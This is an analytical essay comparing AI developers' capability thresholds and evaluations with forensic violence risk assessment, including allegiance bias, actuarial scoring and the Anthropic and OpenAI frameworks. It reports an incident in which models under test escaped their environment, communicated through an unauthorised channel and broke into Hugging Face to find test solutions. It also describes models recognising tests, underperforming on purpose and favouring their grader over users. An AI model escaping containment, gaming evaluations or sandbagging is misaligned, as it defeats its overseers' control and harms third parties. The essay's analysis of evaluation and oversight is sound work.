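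A blocked request may show a developer that somebody wanted to do harm, which testing the model alone can't show. It doesn't show whether the answer would have helped them, but the developer can check by giving the same request to a copy of the model without safeguards and asking experts to judge the result.

In a staged release, a developer first gives the model to a small group of vetted users and widens access if nothing goes wrong. This is a reasonable way to find accidents and faulty safeguards, but it is weak evidence about deliberate misuse because vetted users are the least likely to attempt it. A trouble-free first stage doesn't prove that the model is safe, just as releasing the ten safest of the flagged prisoners would not show how dangerous the rest are.

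Like arrest records, incident records include only what someone noticed and reported. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed security incidents involving their AI systems by August 2026. In Meta's case, a model under development hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company made a configuration error. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that government agencies require incident reports and audit logs for the frontier systems they buy. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

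### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented incident happened during a capability evaluation. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it puts on released products, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet.

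OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what followed. Copies of the models got onto the internet, exchanged information through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for solutions to the test. No one had directed them to do this. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for hacking ability, played a smaller part.

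The intrusion began around 11 July, and OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. One team had noticed some of the warning signs in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand their significance. OpenAI had not been monitoring the main model in these tests. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. A mistaken risk judgement can also go unnoticed, then, because people watch a model less closely when they think it is safe.

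### The decision on Astra

While investigating the break-in, OpenAI also had to decide whether Astra, a model that had played no part in it, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule this out. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model meets that threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

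On 18 August, OpenAI also disclosed, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold and promised to revise its Preparedness Framework. The run restarted ten days later under new safety requirements.

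By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model got a perfect score on an existing hacking test, but it might have seen some of the test in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and also asked experts to assess the model. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, but planned to limit the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.

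The later tests are good evidence that the August warning was right about Astra's capability, although OpenAI did both assessments itself. They don't show that the pause prevented any harm. OpenAI turned the break-in into a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when its assigned task was very hard or impossible. Without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Astra may therefore have been less likely than Sol to cause an incident of this kind, even though it was better at hacking. But Astra may have behaved well because the setup looked like a test.

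OpenAI also checked its safeguards against the incident. It believes that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the break-in, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The second claim is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation.

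### What can one incident show about a threshold?

One incident can prove that a capability is real. Before July, someone could have dismissed high scores on hacking tests as artificial. The July incident made it clear that models could break into a real company without being told to.

This single incident is enough to show a gap between the High and Critical thresholds. The break-in happened during internal testing, when the framework requires safeguards only for Critical models, so a model rated High could run with reduced safeguards. The incident does not prove that OpenAI was wrong to rate GPT-5.6 Sol High rather than Critical, because breaking into one company falls short of exploiting "many" critical systems, and the damage was nowhere near the framework's definition of severe harm.

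A single incident is weak evidence of how often such incidents will happen. If one break-in occurs in a given period, the average rate could, at 95% confidence, be anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 per period, or from about one every 40 periods to more than five in each. The rate would also not carry over to released products, because OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses.

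### Why the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence

No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe, but the record is much too short to suggest that developers have set their thresholds too low. In the earlier illustration based on GovAI's estimate, each of 20 models adds one chance in 2,400 a year of an epidemic. At that risk, the chance of two years without an epidemic from any of them is 98%, and at ten times that risk it is still 85%. Two years without an epidemic therefore multiply the odds in favour of the lower estimate over the higher one by only about 1.16. Multiplying them by 20 would take about 40 such years, with the same 20 models in use throughout.

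Most of the years without a catastrophe so far also involved weaker models than today's, and the most capable models usually had safeguards. The record would look the same if the models couldn't help anyone cause a catastrophe, if nobody had seriously tried, or if the safeguards had stopped those who did. The capability warnings would have been wrong only in the first case.

Smaller incidents happen more often, so evaluators can learn from them sooner. But these incidents may have different causes from the disasters that thresholds are meant to prevent, just as the risk factors for assaults on a ward differ from those for homicide. The models that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. Training them to give up on impossible tasks might have prevented the break-in, but it would not stop a person who wanted to use the same models for an attack.

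## Does it matter who does the scoring?

It matters a good deal who does the scoring. Psychologists who score the same offender from the same file tend to rate him as more dangerous if they think the prosecution has hired them. An AI developer has a bigger stake in the result than a hired psychologist, because it usually earns money if the model passes. It also usually designs the test, runs it and sets the cutoff. Later events seldom show whether a threshold decision was right, so the public mostly has to trust whoever did the scoring.

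### The same files for both sides

*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that depended on deceiving its participants. The researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two instruments, the Static-99R and the Psychopathy Checklist. In return, the experts agreed to come back a few weeks later and score case files for $100 each. Of the 118 who signed up, 108 came back.

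A lawyer told 108 experts about a large case over whether to detain a group of sex offenders indefinitely. He told half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence, and he spent about 15 minutes arguing for that side. The case was invented, and all the experts scored the same files. Only four of them guessed the truth, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

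Psychopathy Checklist scores run from 0 to 40, and courts often hear that a score of 30 or more indicates a psychopath. On the three main files, the prosecution's experts gave scores about three points higher on average than the defence's. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's expert gave a score more than six points higher. Ordinary scoring error would produce that result less than 3% of the time. The experts had less room to differ on a fourth file, which described a man with very few psychopathic traits.

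*Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013), an account of the study, describes a similar but milder effect for the Static-99R. According to Pacific Standard, the prosecution's expert scored the man higher by more than two standard errors, the equivalent of six points on the checklist, in 18 to 20% of pairs. Palo Alto University attributes the difference to how the tools are structured. Static-99R scores depend mostly on facts such as a man's age and convictions, while some checklist items require the assessor to judge how he relates to other people.

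In real trials, lawyers can pick experts who already lean their way. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) points out that random assignment rules this out, so the gap must have come from the experts' belief that they were working for one side. Not every expert showed the effect, but experience, specialty and attitudes to sex offenders made no difference to who did. Many participants thought only other people were vulnerable, with those in public jobs suspecting private practitioners and older experts suspecting younger ones.

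### Disagreement in real cases

In 23 commitment trials in Texas, the state's experts gave the men an average checklist score of 26, and the defence's experts gave the same men 18. In eight of the trials, only the state's expert scored the man at 30 or above, and in none did only the defence's expert do so. The gap between the average scores is more than twice as large as the gap in the experiment, probably in part because the lawyers chose the experts and the defence could leave out an unhelpful score.

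Researchers measure agreement between assessors with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when assessors always give identical scores and close to 0 when one assessor's score doesn't help predict another's. *Rater (dis)agreement on risk assessment measures in sexually violent predator proceedings* (Meeks, Turner and colleagues, 2009) reports it for experts on opposing sides. *Reliability of risk assessment measures used in sexually violent predator proceedings* (Miller, Kimonis and colleagues) reports it for another set of evaluations.

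| Instrument | Meeks and colleagues | Miller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Static-99 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Minnesota Sex Offender Screening Tool–Revised | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Psychopathy Checklist | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Both studies found the best agreement on the Static-99 and the worst on the checklist, so a more structured instrument seems to reduce disagreement but not eliminate it.

It is harder to say which side was right. In *When experts disagreed, who was correct?* (Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2012), two independent raters rescored 44 disputed cases from the files. They agreed almost perfectly with each other (0.95) but hardly at all with the state's experts (0.29) or the defence's (0.14). The raters had no reason to favour the state, yet they gave higher scores than the experts did. They had not met the men, and some offenders may make a better impression in person than on paper, so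 the low agreement does not necessarily mean that both sides were wrong.

Experts who agree on a score can still disagree about what it means. The Static-99R comes with reoffending rates from several groups of offenders, and an expert chooses which to quote. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, surveyed 109 experts and found that their reporting practices differed according to the side they usually worked for. So even with a fixed scoring rule, an expert can make the same man sound more or less dangerous.

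Evaluators also disagree for reasons other than allegiance. In Hawaii, courts rather than lawyers appoint the three experts who evaluate a defendant's mental state, yet *Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Gowensmith, Murrie and Boccaccini, 2013) still found disagreement among them.

### Examinees who know what is at stake

A man facing indefinite detention has every reason to seem calm and sorry in an interview. The designers of many instruments have dealt with this by relying on records, since charm can't change an old conviction. Of the 104 samples in a review by Singh, Grann and Fazel, assessors scored 60 from files alone and only two from interviews alone. (Another 20 used both, and the rest were unclear.)

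One drawback of records is that they change slowly. A man who has become less dangerous may not be able to lower his score, because most of the points come from things he did years ago.

### Designers who test their own instruments

That review, *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013), was mainly about a different conflict of interest. People who design an instrument can earn money from its manuals and training courses, and they often run the studies of its accuracy. The odds that a tool flagged someone were 6.2 times as high for later offenders as for everyone else in the designers' own studies, and 3.1 times as high in independent studies. If a tool flags half of the people who never offend, the designers' figure implies that it catches 86% of offenders, and the independent figure implies 75%.

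In 25 studies, a designer or translator of the tool was also an author. None of them disclosed this conflict of interest, although six of the 16 journals involved asked for such disclosures. An earlier review, *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008), found a smaller gap for the VRAG, the Static-99 and a related tool. The correlation between scores and reoffending was 0.37 in the designers' studies and 0.28 in the others.

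The effect is less certain than it appears from these figures. Only 12 of the samples in the 2013 review came from the tools' designers. When Singh and colleagues counted only people rated high risk as flagged, rather than everyone rated moderate or high, they found no clear difference between designers and other researchers. The VRAG's designers also reanalysed the evidence on their own tools, adding unpublished studies. They reported similar accuracy whoever did the research, but did not run a statistical test.

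Designers may also get better results because they train assessors better and follow the manual more closely, in which case their results show what the tool can do when used well. Singh and colleagues found no link between the effect and the measures of study quality they could check, but many studies reported too little detail to check much. Designers also sometimes publish unfavorable results. Fazel later helped design OxRec, and his own team reported that it predicted far too many reoffenders in the Netherlands.

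### METR's review of Anthropic's February report

In court, the state's expert can challenge a defence expert who scores a man's risk too low. When a developer tests its own model, nobody is paid to argue that the model is dangerous. That makes METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report unusually informative, since it shows in detail how an outsider judges a developer's evidence.

Anthropic's existing tests of how well its models could work on their own were mostly saturated. To argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults with this survey:

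- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 people could have chosen it while believing that the chance was 45%.
- Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.
- One of the five never actually gave the lower answer, but Anthropic still wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold.
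- The survey introduced the question by asking about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

The follow-up is the most serious of these problems, although METR classed it as minor. Suppose four people misread the question, and two answer too high and two too low. If Anthropic asks only the people with high answers to reconsider, it corrects the two mistakes that made the model look dangerous and keeps the two that made it look safe. This can happen even if everyone is honest. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it received only summaries of the conversations.

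METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for different reasons. Its own tests had found limits to the model's abilities, and people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence.

METR expected Anthropic to respond by stating that one participant had never directly answered and by adding the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. These corrections would make the report more accurate but would not make the survey stronger evidence. METR also recommended more participants, neutral wording, an answer such as "below 1%", and measurements that could reveal faster AI progress early. Anthropic's August report gave more weight to such measurements. METR checked those too, which is how the public learned that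 a figure Anthropic had described as below two was 1.97.

### How weak testing hides a capability

A developer can get a reassuring result without falsifying anything, by making little effort to bring out what the model can do. In a hypothetical test, scores form bell curves. With thorough elicitation, models that have a dangerous capability average one standard deviation above the cutoff, and models without it average one below. Hurried testing lowers every score by one standard deviation.

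| | Thorough elicitation | Hurried elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models flagged | 84% | 50% |
| Other models cleared | 84% | 98% |
| Cleared models that are capable, if half of all models are | 16% | 34% |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The hurried test misses half of the capable models, although its AUC is the same as the thorough test's. A model that fails it is even more likely to be dangerous than one that fails the thorough test. Only its passes are less reliable, and a pass is the result the developer hopes for.

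This has happened in a mild form. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it might have got slightly better results in some evaluations with standard techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, but judged that the risk had been minimal. Outside testers have had similar trouble because they were short of time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time to test OpenAI's o3 in 2025 than an earlier model, and that METR expected more elicitation would have produced higher scores.

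Practice has improved since then. Developers now routinely test versions without safeguards, give models tools and try many answers to each question. OpenAI treats a single round's result as a lower bound, but a lower bound doesn't show how much higher the model's real ability is. Employees can't reliably estimate how much higher it is. METR was especially doubtful that survey participants could judge the upper limit of a model they had hardly used.

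### Models that recognise a test

Like prisoners being interviewed, AI models can often tell that they are being tested, and may behave better or perform worse as a result. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what they do. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also found with OpenAI that a model can increasingly favour what its grader rewards over users' instructions during training.

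Suppose a safe model passes a test of its behaviour 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes 20% of the time. If half of all models are unsafe, 17% of those that pass are unsafe. If unsafe models recognise the test half the time, and then pass as often as safe ones, that share rises to 38%. If they always recognise it, the share is 50%, and a pass gives no information about whether a model is safe. A failure is still good evidence that a model is unsafe, as long as unsafe models fail more often than safe ones. When unsafe models recognise the test half the time, 89% of the models that fail are unsafe.

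AI evaluators' main advantage over psychologists is that they can repeat a test thousands of times. Deliberate underperformance also takes away much of this advantage, because repetition averages out random mistakes but can't correct for a model that gives the same wrong answer on purpose every time.

The nearest equivalent to a prisoner's file is a log of what the model did in ordinary work, when there were fewer signs of a test. Such a log is better evidence of how a model tends to behave than of what it can do, because ordinary users rarely ask for the most dangerous things. The developer usually controls these logs, so outsiders need its permission to see them.

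### Outside assessors

Until recently, outside organisations mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting assessors work inside their companies.

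Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who have company equipment, desks and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are much better than those for the February review, when Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether, though it didn't block or redact anything.

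OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for attempts by models to undermine their training or the systems that control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce's review is the AI equivalent of an independent validation study, and it may prove more useful than Apollo's work because a fault in a test affects every model tested with it.

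The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo also obtained the right to disclose the limits it worked under, so readers will at least know what it wasn't allowed to see. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but reached the same conclusion about access.

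An assessor from an outside organisation can still be biased. The experts in the allegiance experiment were outsiders, and a few hundred dollars and a short talk were enough to shift their scores. Anthropic chose METR, and METR depends on Anthropic for access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR's staff is too small, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, and some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR disclosed those ties, and Gyges notes that an accountant with similar ones would normally have to step aside.

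METR published an unfavourable review when Anthropic could have blocked it, which is some evidence that it doesn't favour the company. But one critical review can't rule out a small, consistent bias of the kind the allegiance experiment found in experts who were mostly trying to be fair. Hawaii's courts avoid the problem by choosing the experts themselves, but no public body yet chooses the evaluators for Anthropic or OpenAI.

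### Do outsiders know enough?

Developers can reply that only they know how to test their models properly. They know what was in the training data, can retrain a copy to check a suspicion, and have the most practice at getting good work out of the model. Some of what they know would help attackers or competitors if it became public. OpenAI has described outside assessments as a supplement to its own evaluations.

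METR's review partly supports this reply. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other fields. METR did not investigate that claim in depth because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. An assessor working inside the company could still miss something important if its team had no virologist.

Developers have also reached conclusions against their own interests. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, and Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI research. But we can't tell from these decisions how many closer cases were decided in the developers' favor.

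The reply is a good reason for developers to run the tests, but a much weaker one for them to word the questions, decide which answers to recheck and choose the cutoff. METR found the faults in Anthropic's survey by reading the questionnaire and counting the answers. It needed access to these, but no knowledge of how Opus 4.6 works.

Mad in America lists remedies that forensic researchers have proposed: structured measures, written reasons, and experts who don't know which side hired them. Written reasons may not be enough. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave mock experts a formal method for weighing rival explanations, and those working for the defence still picked out more of the evidence that helped their side. Hiding who hired the expert is more promising but awkward in court cases, where experts usually meet the lawyers.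 It is easier with AI, because a developer can remove the names from a set of transcripts, mix in some from competitors' models, and have people grade them without knowing whose product they might be holding back.

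## Should a score decide, or inform a judgement?

A score from a tested formula usually predicts violence better than a professional's unaided judgement, and professionals who override the score tend to make the prediction worse. Structured professional judgement seems to do about as well as a formula. In 2026 the two best-known AI developers put more weight on written arguments and judgement. The research on violence doesn't show whether they were right, because nobody has fitted an AI threshold to outcomes.

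### Formulas against unaided judgement

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the modern dispute with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared two ways of making a prediction from facts about a person. A clinician can think the case over, or a clerk can put the facts into a formula. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that had tried both, and in all but one the formula did at least as well as the clinicians.

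Later research supports him, though the formulas' advantage is modest. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Clinicians were substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. They did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from an interview.

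One reason to let a score decide is consistency. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention*, an article on the ethics of these assessments, points out that an "unstructured" assessment may have some structure, but this structure varies between clinicians and perhaps even between one clinician's patients. A formula gives the same fact the same weight every time. Clinicians also seldom find out whether they were right, especially about people who stay locked up.

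Monahan's review of the evidence in *The Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* (1981), which included studies of the Baxstrom patients, concluded that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in no more than one of every three predictions of violence over several years, among people in institutions who had been violent before and had a diagnosis of mental illness. That figure is a positive predictive value, so it doesn't show by itself how good the clinicians were. Being right a third of the time would be a respectable result if 10% of the people they assessed were going to be violent, but no better than picking names at random if a third were.

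Two years later the US Supreme Court considered predictions of this kind in a death penalty case. A Texas jury had convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer, and he could receive a death sentence only if the jury found that he would probably commit more violence. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him answered questions about a hypothetical man with his history. One of them, James Grigson, put the chance of further violence at "one hundred percent and absolute". The American Psychiatric Association told the Court that psychiatrists got such long-term predictions wrong at least two times out of three.

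In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the US Supreme Court voted six to three to allow psychiatrists' testimony that Barefoot, whom Texas executed in 1984, would be dangerous in the future. The majority observed that nobody claimed psychiatrists were always wrong about future danger, "only most of the time", and trusted cross-examination to expose weak predictions.

Unaided judgement has some predictive value. Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993), in *The accuracy of predictions of violence to others*, followed patients whom staff at a psychiatric emergency department expected to be violent, and similar patients whom they did not. Within six months, 53% of the patients who had caused concern were violent, compared with 36% of the others. But the staff's predictions about women were no better than chance.

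Because of this record, the VRAG's designers advised clinicians in a 1998 book to replace their own predictions with actuarial scores, not just consider the scores alongside them. A few years earlier, some of the same designers had still allowed clinicians to make small adjustments to the scores.

### Structured professional judgement

Many clinicians thought this went too far. Suppose a man scores −10 on the VRAG and tells a nurse that he will kill his brother when he gets out. The VRAG has no item for threats, so his score stays at −10. The score also doesn't help the hospital decide what to do about him, since treatment can't change how he behaved in elementary school.

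The HCR-20, first published in 1995, was an attempt to keep the consistency of a fixed list of factors without relying on a formula. It also includes some factors that treatment could change. Clinics have mostly preferred this approach, known as structured professional judgement. In one survey, 90% of medium-security units in the UK reported using tools of this kind, according to *A Clinical Feasibility Study of the Forensic Psychiatry and Violence Oxford (FoVOx)*.

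*Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025), a meta-analysis led by Viljoen, provides the best evidence on whether structured tools help. Older reviews often treated court decisions and the like as clinical predictions. This one included only studies that directly compared tools with unstructured judgement, 31 in all, covering 45,673 judgements of risk. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgement did.

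It is much less clear whether a formula beats structured judgement. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2009), in *The accuracy of recidivism risk assessments for sexual offenders*, pooled studies of 45,398 people. They reported the gap between reoffenders and others in standard deviations, which the bell-curve formula converts into an approximate AUC:

| Approach | Gap for sexual reoffending (*d*) | Approximate AUC |
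|---|---|---|
| Actuarial instrument | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Structured professional judgement | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Unstructured judgement | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Here structured judgement barely improved on unstructured judgement, but only a handful of the studies had tested it. Other reviews found no difference between formulas and structured judgement. A summary by Palo Alto University reports that the type of instrument made no significant difference to accuracy, and Ogonah and colleagues found the same pooled AUC for the VRAG and the HCR-20.

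Those comparisons may not test judgement. Researchers often add up the ratings on a structured tool and treat the total as a score, which is how an actuarial instrument works. *Assessing Youth Who Sexually Offended*, a study of tools for adolescents, notes that the evidence of equal accuracy comes from tools used mechanically like this. Some studies found that the professional's final rating did better than the total, but there were too few for a firm conclusion. In one, Douglas, Ogloff and Hart (2003) studied 100 forensic patients and found that final ratings of low, moderate or high risk improved on the HCR-20 scores alone.

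### What happens when professionals override a score

Meehl accepted that a clinician should sometimes overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and the clinician knows he has just broken his leg, the clinician should ignore the formula. But clinicians too often believe they have found an exception of this kind.

Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found three studies in which assessors could adjust an actuarial score for sexual offending, and in all three the adjusted scores were less accurate. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) followed more than 26,000 offenders in Ontario whose assessors used a successor to the LSI-R and could override its risk level. Assessors overrode the level more often for sex offenders, mostly to raise it, and the overrides made the predictions less accurate. *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018)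 reports a similar result from Quebec.

Overriding a score helps only if officers choose the right people often enough. In the earlier example of 100 prisoners, the instrument rated 70 as low risk, and six of them became violent. Suppose officers move 20 of the 70 up to high risk. If they choose at random, they can expect to catch one or two of the six. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, detaining the 20 is justified only if more than 17% of them would become violent, so officers would have to catch at least four of the six. Doing so is hard because the score already reflects the most informative facts about these men. Many overrides also count a fact twice, as when an officer raises a man's risk level because of a serious criminal record that his score already includes.

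Officers have a reason to override a risk score upwards, because people blame them when a released prisoner kills someone but seldom for keeping a harmless one in prison. An AI developer usually has the opposite incentive, since it loses sales when it rates a model as dangerous. When Anthropic asked five employees to reconsider their answers about Opus 4.6, it contacted only those whose answers made the model look more capable.

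AI evaluators probably encounter facts that justify overruling a score more often than parole officers do. For example, a model may have seen a test's questions in training, which is an excellent reason to distrust a high score. When OpenAI had this doubt about Astra, it built a new test instead of just lowering the rating. Nobody has yet compared AI evaluators' judgements with the scores they overruled, so there is no record of how often the evaluators are right.

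### Can a group's rate apply to one person?

Another objection to formulas is that they describe groups, while courts decide about individuals. Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) tried to quantify this problem in *Precision of actuarial risk assessment instruments*. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for each group's reoffending rate on the VRAG and the Static-99, then applied the same interval formula to a single person by setting the sample size to one.

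The hypothetical man who offended at 40 scored 14 on the VRAG, which put him in a bin of about 74 men, 55% of whom reoffended. The formula gives an interval from 44% to 66% for that group, but from 7% to 96% with a sample size of one. Hart and colleagues concluded that such instruments can't estimate an individual's risk with reasonable certainty, and that assessors should use them with great caution or not at all.

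Statisticians objected almost at once. Mossman and Sellke replied in the same journal in 2007, and Imrey and Dawid (2015) examined the argument at length in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* and found it "seriously mistaken in many particulars". The main mistake is to treat the sample size as one when a court applies the 55% estimate to one man. The estimate still comes from 74 men.

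The formula gives a wide interval even when the probability is known exactly. If a coin is known to be fair, the chance of heads on the next toss is exactly 50%, but entering 50% and a sample size of one into the formula gives an interval of 5% to 95%. The interval is wide because a single toss must come up heads or tails, not because there is any doubt about the 50%. If the argument worked, it would rule out every use of probability for a single case, including a surgeon's estimate that a patient has a 2% chance of dying in an operation.

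Part of the objection is right. The group intervals are wide enough to matter. Even in the top bin, where all of about nine men reoffended, the interval goes down to 70%. The men in a bin may also differ in ways the items don't record. A rate of 55% could describe 100 men who each have a 55% risk, or 50 men at 90% and 50 at 20%, and the score would be the same in both cases. In the second case, a court that could tell the two groups apart would make far better decisions than one that treated every man as a 55% risk.

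This is a good reason to look for more evidence about the man, but not to discard the rate. A judge who ignores the rate still has to estimate the man's risk, usually from memories of other defendants, who are also a group but are recorded much less carefully.

The remaining part of the objection is more serious for AI. Evaluators don't need a group rate when they test directly what a model can do. But when they use a benchmark score to infer that a model would help a novice in the laboratory, they are relying on how much earlier models with similar scores helped. There are very few such models, and most are closely related, so a new model with unusual training may not resemble any of them.

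### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy specified the safeguards required at each level of capability, and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund's GovAI commentary, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

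Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. The old policy would have required, at a higher level, protection against governments stealing model weights, but the new version makes this a recommendation for the whole industry. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out the risk from its models and its reasons for going ahead. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "no hard commitments". Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve the Risk Report if the decision to proceed depends partly on how little a model adds to existing risk.

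Anthropic gave several reasons for changing its rules. Its evaluations often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, as with Opus 4 in 2025. It also argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. And the old rules discouraged it from finding that a model had crossed a threshold, because that finding could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A psychologist who had scored a man at 20 would face similar pressure if a score of 21 meant automatic detention for life.

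The critics' main complaint is that Anthropic broke a promise. Mowshowitz wrote that many people had relied on the old commitments in making important decisions. But the first version already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Still, Williams and Freund note that many people read the commitment as binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

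Critics also doubt that the new rules can restrain anyone. The policy now asks for a "strong argument" in place of fixed safeguards, and Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic itself decides whether it has made one. A company can always convince itself with its own argument if enough money depends on it. He also worries that without a commitment to pause, Anthropic will stop maintaining the ability to do so.

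Williams and Freund were hostile to the rewrite at first but became more favourable. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the commitment and fallen behind when the time came to pause. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could admit that it was unlikely to pause alone, and publish its reasoning. They prefer the third option, though they wanted more firm commitments and think Anthropic is still largely "grading its own homework".

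### Did fixed triggers claim too much precision?

Defenders of the rewrite are right that the tests were imprecise. One of Anthropic's tests for Opus 4 had 33 questions about biological weapons and a threshold of 27 correct answers, or about 82%. A model that would get exactly that share of such questions right in the long run could easily score anything from 23 to 31 on a particular set of 33, and it would fall short of the threshold about 39% of the time.

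But imprecision alone is a weak reason to give up a fixed rule. The Supreme Court left Florida's imprecise IQ cutoff in place but required the state to consider more evidence when a score was close to it. Anthropic did something similar in 2025 when it gave Opus 4 the stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out the need for them. The old rule worked reasonably well in that case, mainly because those safeguards weren't too burdensome. It would have been much harder to follow if it had required a pause.

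Meehl's evidence doesn't justify the fixed rules either. The VRAG predicts violence better than unaided judgement because its designers derived the weights from data on 618 men whose later behaviour they knew. The thresholds in AI policies were chosen by judgement, without outcomes to fit them to. A threshold of 27 out of 33 is an expert's opinion expressed as a number, and there is no reason to expect it to be more accurate than an opinion in words.

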